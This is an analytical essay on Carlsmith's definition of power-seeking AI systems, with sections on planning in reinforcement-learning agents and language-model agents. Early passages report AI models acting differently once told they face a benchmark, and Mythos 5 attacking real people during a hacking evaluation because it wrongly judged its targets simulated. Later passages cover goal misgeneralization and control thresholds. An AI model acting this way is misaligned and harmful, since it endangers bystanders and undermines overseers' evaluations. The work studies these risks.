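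The drop shows that information about a test can strongly affect what Fable 5.2 does, at least on this task. It doesn't show that the model could have recognized the test by itself, because the instructions told it. The reason for the change is unclear. Fable 5.2 might have predicted what the testers would do if they saw it cheat, learned to be more careful whenever it sees the word "benchmark", or taken the line as a hint that the user didn't want shortcuts. Only the first explanation involves planning around its own situation. The post describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

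A model can also act on a mistaken idea of its situation. In a security incident in July 2026, AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking abilities when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the circumstances in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model had correctly recognised that it was in an evaluation, but it was mistaken about what the evaluation included.

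The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. One possible explanation is that it didn't use this knowledge while planning, in which case it would resemble the delivery company whose route planner never uses the language model. Another is that it used the knowledge but gave the harm too little weight. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, so this gap between a model's answers and its actions is not unique to Mythos 5.

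Asking a model questions can't reliably show whether it meets Carlsmith's definition. A model could give excellent answers about computing power and shutdown and still not use that knowledge when it acts. Another might play down its knowledge in conversation but rely on it in a task. A test for strategic awareness would change how much an agent could gain from power, or how likely an attempt to gain it was to succeed, and check whether the agent's plans changed to match. Tests of whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated don't do this.

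### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind has tried to base a threshold for safety decisions on a related ability, *instrumental reasoning*, which means working out which steps would help achieve a goal. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes an approach to misalignment that aims to detect when models might develop a "baseline instrumental reasoning ability" that could let them undermine human control without further safeguards. The company called the approach exploratory and its capability levels for misalignment illustrative, so it didn't attach explicit criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

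Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* changed the label. On April 17, 2026, the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains, according to an update to its original announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). These are separate from its Critical Capability Levels, which identify the threats that call for the strictest safeguards. The entry for misalignment is now the "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level", and no level has "instrumental reasoning" in its name. The entry appears in the same section as the critical levels for machine-learning research because version 3.1 merged the two areas, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

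The new name matches the two abilities that Phuong and colleagues set out to test. It also better describes something a company can measure, since "instrumental reasoning" could cover planning anything from a shopping trip to a coup. But neither name refers to knowledge of what gaining power would bring about. A model could reach a threshold for stealth and situational awareness because it was good at recognizing and using details of its immediate surroundings, even if it understood little about how institutions work. Such a model might be able to avoid correction without being strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense.

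Google applied both critical and tracked levels under the heading "Loss of Control" in its October 2026 safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The analysis of version 3.1 calls the tracked levels an improvement but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

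## Whether the three properties are well defined and can come apart

Four of the reviewers Open Philanthropy recruited for Carlsmith's report asked for clearer definitions. Garfinkel asked what planning adds to the argument, and whether it matters if a system is one neural network or a loose collection of parts. David Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how much a system must understand to count as strategically aware. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, also found strategic awareness unclear, and an anonymous computer scientist had doubts about the definition of APS systems as a whole.

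Garfinkel still thought the concept was a large improvement on "transformative AI" and "AGI". He told Open Philanthropy that some fuzziness was inevitable when discussing AI systems that nobody had built yet. Clearer definitions would probably not have satisfied Thorstad, who argued in 2026 that none of the leading defenses of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support the argument about power-seeking.

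### How much of the disagreement comes from the definition

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives twelve reviewers' probabilities for premise 1, that people will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost by 2070. They range from 10% (the philosopher David Wallace) to more than 99% (an anonymous computer scientist), though the computer scientist may have written 0.99% instead. Without that answer, the range is 10% to 90%.

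Most of this spread probably reflects different forecasts of AI progress. Wallace, Garfinkel (30%) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (25%) gave low answers, and all three expected such systems to arrive later than Carlsmith did. Thorstad and Lifland, who found strategic awareness unclear, gave 75% and 65%, close to Carlsmith's 65%.

In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith put the probability of APS systems by 2030 at about 20%, and the reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo put it at about 50%. They argued about how much computing power companies would use for training and what it would achieve, and hardly at all about what the term meant. They agreed that larger language models would probably keep improving for a while. Kokotajlo thought they mainly disagreed about whether models that predicted text as well as humans and beat them on multiple-choice tests would be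 APS systems. That is partly a forecast, but it also depends on what the definition requires.

The definition may have affected some answers more directly. Garfinkel's summary of the argument starts from the full automation of large and important areas of human activity, such as the design and production of new technologies. Carlsmith said the summary was basically in line with what he meant, but his definition also covers a system that is superhuman only at hacking or persuasion, which seems easier to build. Garfinkel may have answered 30% partly because he had a more demanding standard in mind.

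Forecasts from superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, allow a cleaner comparison. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of them about Carlsmith's premises and about AGI. By May 2023, the group's median forecast was 80% for APS systems by 2070 but only 40% for AGI by the same year. Both numbers came from the same project, so general optimism or pessimism about AI can't easily explain the gap. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith accepts that the numbers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but leaves open whether that difference justifies such a large gap.

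One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, based on two definitions of strategic awareness. The two answers for premise 1 averaged 91.5%, so neither can have been below 83%. The choice of definition made little difference to this forecaster's answer on premise 1.

Vagueness in the definition matters more as AI systems approach the threshold. In 2021, people could agree on the definition and still disagree by decades about when any system would meet it. By late 2026, two people could know exactly what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has advanced capability, because only one of them counts persuasion in text conversations as a large enough task.

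### The eight combinations

Carlsmith deliberately defines strategic awareness only for agentic planners. He told Garfinkel that he wanted strategically aware systems to be, by definition, in a position to notice and respond to incentives to gain power. Strictly speaking, strategic awareness therefore includes agentic planning, so any system with advanced capability and strategic awareness is an APS system.

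The definition also has no term for a system that understands power about as well as people do but doesn't plan. A reasonable name is *strategically informed*. A planner could also be strategically informed without being strategically aware, if it didn't use that knowledge when planning.

In the table below, the third property is being strategically informed, and informed planners are assumed to use their knowledge when they plan. This allows eight combinations. Carlsmith's definition allows only six, because it rules out strategic awareness without planning.

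| Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategically informed | Example | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A thermostat | Ordinary malfunctions |
| No | No | Yes | Imagined: a chatbot that explains coups as well as a good journalist, purely by predicting text | Bad advice |
| No | Yes | No | AlphaGo and, probably, self-driving cars | None from AlphaGo, crashes from cars |
| No | Yes | Yes | Imagined: an office assistant that plans its work and understands budgets and shutdown, but does no important job better than an expert | It might seek power, but people could usually stop it unless it had a great many copies |
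| Yes | No | No | Imagined: a program that turns the code of any software directly into a way of breaking in | Misuse by criminals or governments |
| Yes | No | Yes | Scientist AI, if it worked as its designers hope | Misuse, or use as part of a planner |
| Yes | Yes | No | Imagined: a planner that develops materials better than any laboratory, but models only chemistry and equipment | Accidents and toxic products, but no plan to avoid shutdown |
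| Yes | Yes | Yes | Imagined: a superhuman hacking program that understands what control of a bank would let it do | The power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument |

A system without planning can do enormous harm, but a person or some other software has to choose the target. A planner that isn't strategically aware may choose a harmful course by itself, but it won't recognize people's ability to stop it as an obstacle to its plans.

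Some of these systems would be easier than others to turn into APS systems. Ordinary software could supply the planning for Scientist AI by repeatedly querying it about what to do next. Giving the materials planner an understanding of human institutions would take more work, although connecting it to a language model might be enough. A safety case that relies on a system lacking one of the properties should therefore also explain how hard that property would be to add.

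A system can also have properties that its parts lack. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates a chief executive's long-term planning with several programs. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that should score well, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together, the programs plan with strategic awareness to raise the company's earnings in ways the judges would accept, although none of them pursues that goal on its own.

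*Decomposing agency* makes a similar case more generally. It splits agency into goals, the capacity to carry out actions, situational awareness and the capacity to plan, and points out that human systems already separate them. A commenter warns that parts chosen at random will probably work less well together than parts that have adapted to each other, citing bureaucracies as evidence. If separating the parts makes systems much less efficient, companies will have a reason to build more unified ones.

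### Does superhuman strategy require strategic awareness?

Political and military strategy are about gaining, keeping and using power, so it is hard to imagine a system that plans better than the best strategists without being strategically aware. To choose between capturing a port and a capital, a war planner has to predict what controlling each would make possible. Carlsmith says that people who want AI systems to pursue business, military and political goals will have an incentive to give them the world models needed for sophisticated strategy, but he doesn't say that superhuman strategy entails strategic awareness.

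The connection could fail in two ways. First, a planner might understand power in general but not represent itself. It could predict what a general would do with two more divisions, but have no representation of the computer it runs on or the officers who could turn it off. It would fail Carlsmith's rough test, because both of his sample questions, about more computing power and about shutdown, concern the system itself. I wouldn't rely on that gap for safety, though, because a good war planner has to consider attacks on its own side's command systems, and it would then have to represent what happens if it stops working.

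A system might also become superhuman at strategy without planning, by fighting millions of simulated wars and keeping the habits that led to victory. AlphaStar did something like this in StarCraft, and Carlsmith was unsure whether it planned. But real politics is much harder to simulate than StarCraft, and opponents can change the rules. Habits that worked in the simulator might fail as soon as an ally behaved in a new way.

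Even if superhuman strategy did guarantee strategic awareness, the third property would not be redundant. Advanced capability requires superhuman performance at *some* tasks that bring power, and strategy is only one candidate. A program could find flaws in software or design engines without any idea of what a government is. Persuasion is an intermediate case, because changing one person's mind about a policy requires some understanding of what that person believes, but not of what the persuader could do with a million supporters.

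### Does success at new tasks require planning?

Carlsmith notes that some tasks leave little room for trial and error, and this is true of many tasks that could bring power. A company can launch a new product only once, and an army can't practice the same invasion a hundred times. If a system reliably did well at such tasks, the most natural explanation would be that it plans.

But he warns against inferring too much from how people do things. The self-driving cars of 2021 drove with little big-picture understanding, though someone might have expected driving to require a lot of it. It was also unclear whether GPT-3-like systems planned when they wrote complex code.

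Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a new task. A task may be new to the person who sets it but resemble thousands of examples in a model's training data. The physicists who tested AI systems in 2026 chose unpublished problems, but one was to redo a published calculation in four dimensions instead of five. A system could solve this problem largely by adapting a familiar method. Success is better evidence of planning when no similar solution exists and the system has to deal with consequences it couldn't have learned from examples.

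So neither connection is strict enough to make one of the properties redundant, but the properties may still occur together because of how people build AI systems. Carlsmith compares this to a market for tables in which the cheapest material is flammable wood. Manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even though customers don't want them and might pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, if the cheapest way to build a good research system is to train a planner on text from the internet, companies will build strategically aware planners even for research that requires neither planning nor strategic awareness.

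Carlsmith nevertheless puts more weight on the usefulness of planning and awareness than on the available techniques or the chance that these properties will emerge by accident. He says he would be substantially comforted if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done.

### Garfinkel's merged definition

If the three properties tend to go together, a single property might be able to replace them. For this purpose, Garfinkel proposed testing whether a system can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. In his view, a system that passes must also be able to plan, be strategically aware and be capable enough to gain a worrying amount of power. The proposal also suggests a simple description, which Carlsmith liked, of the problem developers may face. They would have to build systems that can work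 out how to seize power but choose not to.

He objected to the definition itself because it drops the comparison with the world of 2021 and its defenses, and because it includes oracles, which can work out plans without pursuing any objective. An oracle could correctly tell its users which of its possible answers would give it power over them, without ever choosing an answer to gain that power.

Garfinkel's own summary of the argument avoids the second objection by describing an APS system as able to predict the results of power-granting actions "when engaged in planning", which excludes an oracle that doesn't plan. Specifying the defenses of 2021 could answer the other objection. But the definition would then include planning, accurate prediction about power and a standard of capability tied to a particular time, which is very close to Carlsmith's original three parts.

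Whether a system meets the merged definition also depends on what it has access to. Suppose a mediocre digital assistant can read all of its owner's private messages. It might correctly predict that blackmail would give it lasting power over the owner, although it does nothing better than a competent human. Garfinkel's definition would arguably include this assistant, while Carlsmith's would not. Including it is useful when choosing which permissions to give an assistant, but it means that an argument about the disempowerment of humanity would also cover systems that threaten only one household.

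It also helps to keep the properties separate because developers could try to remove them separately, for example by limiting a system's planning or restricting what it can learn about institutions. If a definition tested for all three at once, developers could learn whether the combination was dangerous, but not which property to change.

### Why dependence changes the probabilities

Whether the properties go together also affects the chance that a future system will have all of them. Imagine a forecaster who wants the probability that the leading AI system of some future year will be an APS system. The numbers here are illustrative, and awareness has the looser meaning of being strategically informed. The forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the system will have advanced capability. If it does, there is a 90% chance that it will plan, and if it has both properties, there is a 90%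 chance that it will be aware. Then:

P(A) × P(planning given A) × P(awareness given both) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405

Another forecaster estimates each property separately and gets overall probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Treating the properties as independent gives a much lower answer:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18

The two forecasters can agree on how likely each property is on its own. Suppose the leading system has advanced capability in 500 of 1,000 imagined futures, and 450 of those 500 systems plan. If 150 of the other 500 systems also plan, the overall rate of planning is 60%, the second forecaster's figure. The same can be true of awareness. The second forecaster mistakenly assumes that a system with advanced capability is no more likely to plan than any other system.

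The overall rates alone put only loose limits on how many systems have all three properties. If 50% of systems have advanced capability, 60% have planning and 60% have strategic awareness, the share with all three could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It can't be higher than 50% because only half of the systems have advanced capability. It could be zero because the shares lacking each property (50%, 40% and 40%) add up to 130%, which is enough for every system to lack at least one.

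If these numbers replaced Carlsmith's probability for premise 1 and his other five probabilities stayed the same, the estimated risk of catastrophe would be about 3.2% with the first method and 1.4% with the second. Premise 1 is strictly about what people *could* build. It seems likely that a developer able to reach advanced capability could also add planning and awareness, since many of the same methods would help with all three. Premise 2 covers whether developers would want to add them.

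Carlsmith asks for the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. This accounts for dependence between premises if people follow the instruction, which is hard to do. Garfinkel's six answers multiply to about 0.4%, and he later wrote that he was surprised because he would have expected a couple of percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the overall risk was 1%. Multiplying medians can by itself produce such a gap, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone ignored the connections between premises.

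Premise 1 makes the problem harder to detect because it combines all three properties into a single probability estimate. A reviewer who answered 30% might have thought advanced capability unlikely, or might have thought it likely but multiplied by low probabilities for planning and awareness, treating them as independent. Asking about each property separately, conditional on the others, would distinguish these two cases.

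### Properties that come in amounts

All three properties come in degrees. A system can outperform experts by a little or a lot, plan two steps ahead or two hundred, and understand institutions at the level of a teenager or a diplomat. Carlsmith turns these scales into a yes-or-no class because he needs claims that can be assigned probabilities and could turn out to be false. "People will build an APS system by 2070" is vague but meets both conditions, whereas "AI systems will become more capable, better at planning and more aware" is so weak that almost everyone could accept it.

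The drawback is that a system can far exceed the standard for one property and still fall outside the class because it narrowly misses the standard for another. A program that hacked vastly better than any human team, but predicted the results of gaining power slightly less well than an ordinary person, would not be an APS system. A program that barely beat the best human persuaders and only matched ordinary people's understanding of power would be one if it planned, even though most people would be more worried about the first program.

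How much awareness power-seeking requires also depends on the opportunity. An agent needs very little understanding to see that accepting an online form's offer of ten times its current budget would help with its task. It would need far more to see what it could do with control of a government ministry. Human-level understanding is a convenient reference point, but power-seeking may not start there.

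Forecasters could reduce this problem by giving probabilities for several levels of each property, though they would have many more questions to answer. A single cutoff is also a problem for regulators, because developers can aim just below it. A company whose system met two of the three conditions by a wide margin could avoid the rules by keeping the third slightly under the limit.

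## Reinforcement-learning agents: what they plan and what they know

Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if it does something close enough to what people do when they plan a trip. This is hard to check for most AI systems, but in small game-playing agents, researchers can look for plans inside the network, change them and see whether the agent's moves change too.

### Learning from reward, with and without a model

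In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and one careless move can make a level impossible. In one version used for research, an agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

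An untrained agent moves more or less at random. A common training method has the network estimate how many points it will earn from its current position, then compares the estimate with what happens. If a move leads to more points than expected, training makes that move more likely in similar positions. The change to the network's weights is proportional to

(G − V) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is what the agent has observed, a is the move it made, and π(a | s) is the probability its policy gave to that move. G is the total reward that followed, usually with later rewards counting for less, and V is the network's estimate of that total. The ∇ term is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make the move more likely. If V was 6 and G was 9, the difference is 3, and the update makes the move more likely. If the agent jammed a box into a corner and G was −5, the difference is −11, and the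 update makes the move less likely.

This is *model-free* learning, because the method doesn't predict what the warehouse will look like after a move. *Model-based* learning uses a model of the environment to try out moves before making them. A model-free commuter takes the road that has usually been quickest, while a model-based commuter who hears that a bridge has closed can work out a detour they have never driven.

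The labels "model-based" and "model-free" describe how developers build and train an agent, not what the trained network does internally. A model-free method might produce a network that plans, if planning earns more reward than habit does.

### One move by AlphaZero

AlphaZero and MuZero are clear cases of planning because their designers wrote the planning into the software. Suppose AlphaZero is playing chess and has three reasonable moves. Its neural network looks at the position and gives a probability of 60% to capturing a pawn, 30% to retreating a bishop and 10% to sacrificing a knight. These are only suggestions about which moves are worth examining, much like a strong player's first impression. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

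The program then runs a tree search. Each simulation follows one possible line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not examined yet. The network estimates the value of that position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and the search averages this number into the record of every move that led there. To decide which move to simulate next, it picks the one with the highest score on

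Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the move so far, P is the network's first suggestion, n is the number of simulations the move has had, and N is the total for all moves. The constant c controls how readily the search explores moves it has neglected. After 20 simulations, with c set to 1, the record might look like this:

| Move | P | n | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | 0.60 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
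| Retreat the bishop | 0.30 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Sacrifice the knight | 0.10 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The next simulation goes to the sacrifice, although the network initially rated it poorly. If that simulation ends in a position worth 0.60, the average for the sacrifice rises to (3 × 0.40 + 0.60) ÷ 4, or 0.45. As the search continues, more and more simulations go to the sacrifice, and at the end the program plays the move it has simulated most often.

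Each part of agentic planning is easy to identify here. The world model is the rules of chess, which determine what position follows each move. The criteria rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and the value estimate predicts how well a position will turn out by those criteria. The agent uses the simulation counts to choose its move.

MuZero does the same without knowing the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions it learns. The first turns the board or screen into an internal state, the second predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward from a possible move, and the third suggests moves and estimates the state's value. MuZero runs 800 simulations for each move in a board game and 50 in an Atari game. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly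 exceeded it at Go.

In Atari games, MuZero also did well when it chose moves from its network's first suggestions, without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the network had already absorbed the benefits of search, since training had repeatedly adjusted its suggestions to match the search results. An agent that planned during training can therefore choose good moves later without planning, so good moves alone don't show whether it is planning.

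### Learned planning in Sokoban

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without built-in search or a supplied model. Their main agent has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, carrying its internal state from one move to the next. They trained it on Sokoban by model-free learning, and it solved 99% of new levels drawn from the same source as its training levels.

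The researchers judged planning by behavior alone, reasoning that a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time. The agent had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When it was made to stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network with memory did not improve with the extra steps.

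These results suggest planning, but a large collection of good habits might also generalize, and some habits might need a few steps to settle. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside an agent of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them, which is close to Carlsmith's definition.

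They first trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute.

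A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then changed the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as one it would never use and to point it toward the long one. Edits to the agent's own path made it solve the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Edits to the path of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

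The evidence that the agent *evaluates* plans was weaker. It consisted mainly of examples in which the agent seemed to start on an obvious route, find it blocked and switch to another.

A separate team, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), got mixed results on harder levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction had the intended effect 49% of the time on average, or 82% when success with any of the three alternative directions counted. The figures for the agent's own direction were only 7% and 21%. This looks like a partial failure to replicate Bush and colleagues, although the levels and editing method differed. They also found no sign that the network compared several plans and picked the best, but they had low confidence in that result.

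Their next paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the same network builds its plans, which accounts for much of the discrepancy. They found that the agent's own path affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box, and the earlier tests had not separated those cases. They also found that parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, represent movement in particular directions. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right.

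The network extends these paths one square at a time. This requires a partial model of the game, since the network has to represent where a push to the right would put a box. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another route can replace it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. Erasing the contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The main features also appeared in four other networks that the researchers had trained separately.

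### Looking ahead in chess

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the judgments of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that does search. The network plays at close to grandmaster level by evaluating the current position, without software that tries out sequences of moves. Its strength doesn't show whether it looks ahead internally or has learned an enormous number of rules of thumb.

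Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied this question in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. They tested the network that suggests moves without the program's tree search. This network is about as strong as the one Ruoss and colleagues trained, and information passes through its 15 layers once. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't, since these seemed the most likely to require look-ahead.

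In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it finds the knight move. To test this, the researchers changed the board slightly so that the correct move no longer worked, then copied the network's activity at a single square from the altered position into the original one. Copying the activity at the square of White's second move (h4 here) was equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the equivalent cut was only to about 37%.

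They also traced one route this information takes. A single connection in the twelfth layer, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, often carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. Removing it sharply reduced the probability of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read White's second move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

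Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disrupting a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if the network weighs the two against each other. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, though they were fainter for more distant moves. Cruz could not tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

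Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move each layer would choose and collected 8,648 puzzles that a middle layer solved but the final layer got wrong. The network showed all the signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, and in 97% of them its own value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than after the move it chose. The last layers tend to favor safe play, and most of the missed solutions were sacrifices. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

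Carlsmith's definition requires a system to select its actions based on its plans, and in these positions the network doesn't. The same network can select one move by look-ahead and the next by a cautious habit. It can still be a planner, since Carlsmith doesn't expect planners to plan all the time, but finding a planning mechanism in a system is not enough to predict what the system will do.

### What this settles about planning

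The Sokoban network very probably plans in Carlsmith's loose sense, which requires only that simulated results help determine what a system does. It represents future pushes, abandons routes that run into obstacles, and takes a different route when researchers edit the one it represents. Its simulations are crude because it extends paths instead of simulating complete future boards, but a person solving the same puzzle might well do something similar. The chess network is a less certain case because its look-ahead is shorter and nobody has worked out its whole procedure.

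A chess network with fifteen layers can do some look-ahead in a single pass, though Garfinkel had doubted that a network could plan this way without a huge number of layers. His underlying point still has some support, because look-ahead takes sequential steps and the network's look-ahead fades within a few moves.

The Sokoban network also has the ability Garfinkel emphasized most: it reaches better decisions when it has more time. But its weights stay fixed after training, so the computation it does on one level wouldn't help if it was given the same level again. It therefore doesn't plan in the strictest sense, which requires planning to improve the policy. People can still disagree about which definition of planning to use, but the experiments show that developers can produce a planner in the looser sense without designing one.

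Researchers don't know how often reinforcement-learning agents learn to plan. Sokoban heavily rewards foresight, and the network's internal layout matches the game's grid, which probably makes routes easy to represent. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent trained on a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

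### Why the reward is not automatically the objective

Once training ends, developers can stop calculating the reward and the agent will act just as before. If it plans, it ranks outcomes by its own objective, and training only guarantees that pursuing this objective earned high reward in the situations that came up during training.

The best-known illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded for reaching the coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully.

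Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned exactly the same reward in every training level, so the reward didn't favor either goal. More practice on the same levels wouldn't have helped. In the new levels, the agents kept their skills but didn't use them for the intended goal.

The CoinRun agents may have had the wrong objective, but their behavior doesn't prove it, because a habit of running right and jumping over things would produce the same behavior. In Carlsmith's terms, an agent that only has habits has no objective that could be wrong. CoinRun does show that an agent can act competently without doing what the designers rewarded, which is worrying whether or not the agent plans.

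The Sokoban network provides more direct evidence, because researchers know that it plans and can see how it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in its path channels don't reflect the length of a route, even though its reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each step. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because a short path reaches the box sooner as the network extends it, and the agent tends to follow the first path that connects. By exploiting this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two routes.

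This difference between reward and objective is harmless, since it only adds a few steps in a warehouse, but the agent's good scores would not have revealed it. AlphaZero's designers know which number represents winning because they built the search around it. When a network learns to plan by itself, researchers have to examine its internals to find the criteria it plans by. Taufeeque and colleagues did this with a network of about 1.3 million weights, many thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

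### Seizing ramps by plan or by habit

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders locked a ramp in place, which paid off only later, when a seeker needed the ramp and couldn't move it. It looks as if the hiders had thought about what their opponents would do.

The order of events suggests a simpler explanation, trial and error. The hiders learned to lock up ramps only after seekers had started using them to climb over the walls and the hiders had begun to lose reward. Agents that could simulate their opponents well might have seen the danger earlier.

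But this is evidence about how the agents acquired the strategy, and a fully trained hider might still plan within each round. The Sokoban agent also learned by trial and error, and it learned to plan. Researchers could test the hiders in a room where the ramps were too short to reach over the walls. A planner with a good model of ramps would leave them alone, while an agent acting from habit would still lock them. Researchers could also try to read the seekers' predicted route from a hider's network, edit that prediction, and see whether the hider then guarded a different wall. Without such results, Carlsmith's uncertainty about how much these agents planned still seems right.

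If the hiders planned, they worked out that controlling objects would help them, which would be a small example of instrumental convergence. If they had only a habit, the experiment shows that training can reward seizing resources, but it gives little reason to expect the same agents to seize a new kind of resource the first time they come across it.

### Planners that know only a board

The Sokoban agent also learned to give itself more computing time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often walks in circles at the start of a level, before making any move it can't undo. Its plan changes 60% faster while it circles than at other times. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, but it would lose far more by making a fatal mistake, so training reinforced the delay.

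The agent behaves as though it understood the value of computing power, which is part of Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness. But its known plans represent boxes, targets, walls and its own route, with nothing that represents computation. Walking in circles is probably a habit that happens to give the planner more time, and the agent would have no way to apply the lesson to a faster processor or a second computer.

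MuZero's training does even less to produce a model of its operators. Its internal state only has to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and good moves, and doesn't have to match the board or the screen. An engineer who switches off the machine between games doesn't affect the score of any game, so representing the engineer wouldn't improve MuZero's predictions. MuZero would therefore still not be an APS system, however well it planned.

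A training environment could produce strategic awareness from reward alone only if power affected the score. For example, a version of Sokoban might have a control room where the agent could switch on a second processor to plan further ahead. A technician might sometimes shut the agent down before it has finished, and the agent could see what tends to bring the technician in. The agent would then earn points by predicting the effects of extra computing power and of shutdown.

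Even so, the agent might learn only to flip the switch and avoid the technician. The environment would have to vary a great deal before a general model became more useful than a list of habits. In some levels the processor might not be worth using, and in others the agent might have to persuade the technician, pay for electricity or share the machine with a rival. Episodes would also have to last long enough for power gained early to benefit the agent later.

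An agent that mastered all of this would understand power in its simulated warehouse. But strategic awareness requires understanding power in the real world, where technicians have the support of colleagues, employers and laws. To teach the agent this, a game designer would have to simulate a large part of human society or give the agent another source of knowledge about it.

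## Whether language-model agents plan in the required sense

In 2021, Carlsmith could not tell from GPT-3's text whether it planned. People now have more to examine, because researchers have learned to read and alter some of the activity inside language models, and companies have built agents whose text triggers actions.

### One software task and three places to plan

Suppose a shop's website sometimes charges customers twice, and the owner asks a language-model agent to fix it. The scaffold gives the model the request and a list of tools. The model writes that customers may be clicking the payment button twice, or that the site may be repeating its request when the bank is slow to answer, and that the payment log would show which. It then writes an instruction to open the log. The scaffold opens it and returns the contents, which point to repeated requests. The model edits the code and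 runs the shop's tests, and one fails. The model writes that this fix breaks refunds, undoes the edit and tries another.

A language model could plan while computing a single word. It runs its whole network for each word it writes, and when it writes the first word of the new code, the network may already represent how that code will end. Planning could also occur in the written reasoning, where the model compares two causes and predicts what the log would contain. Or it could occur in the loop of tools, notes and retries, where the note about refunds changes what the agent tries next.

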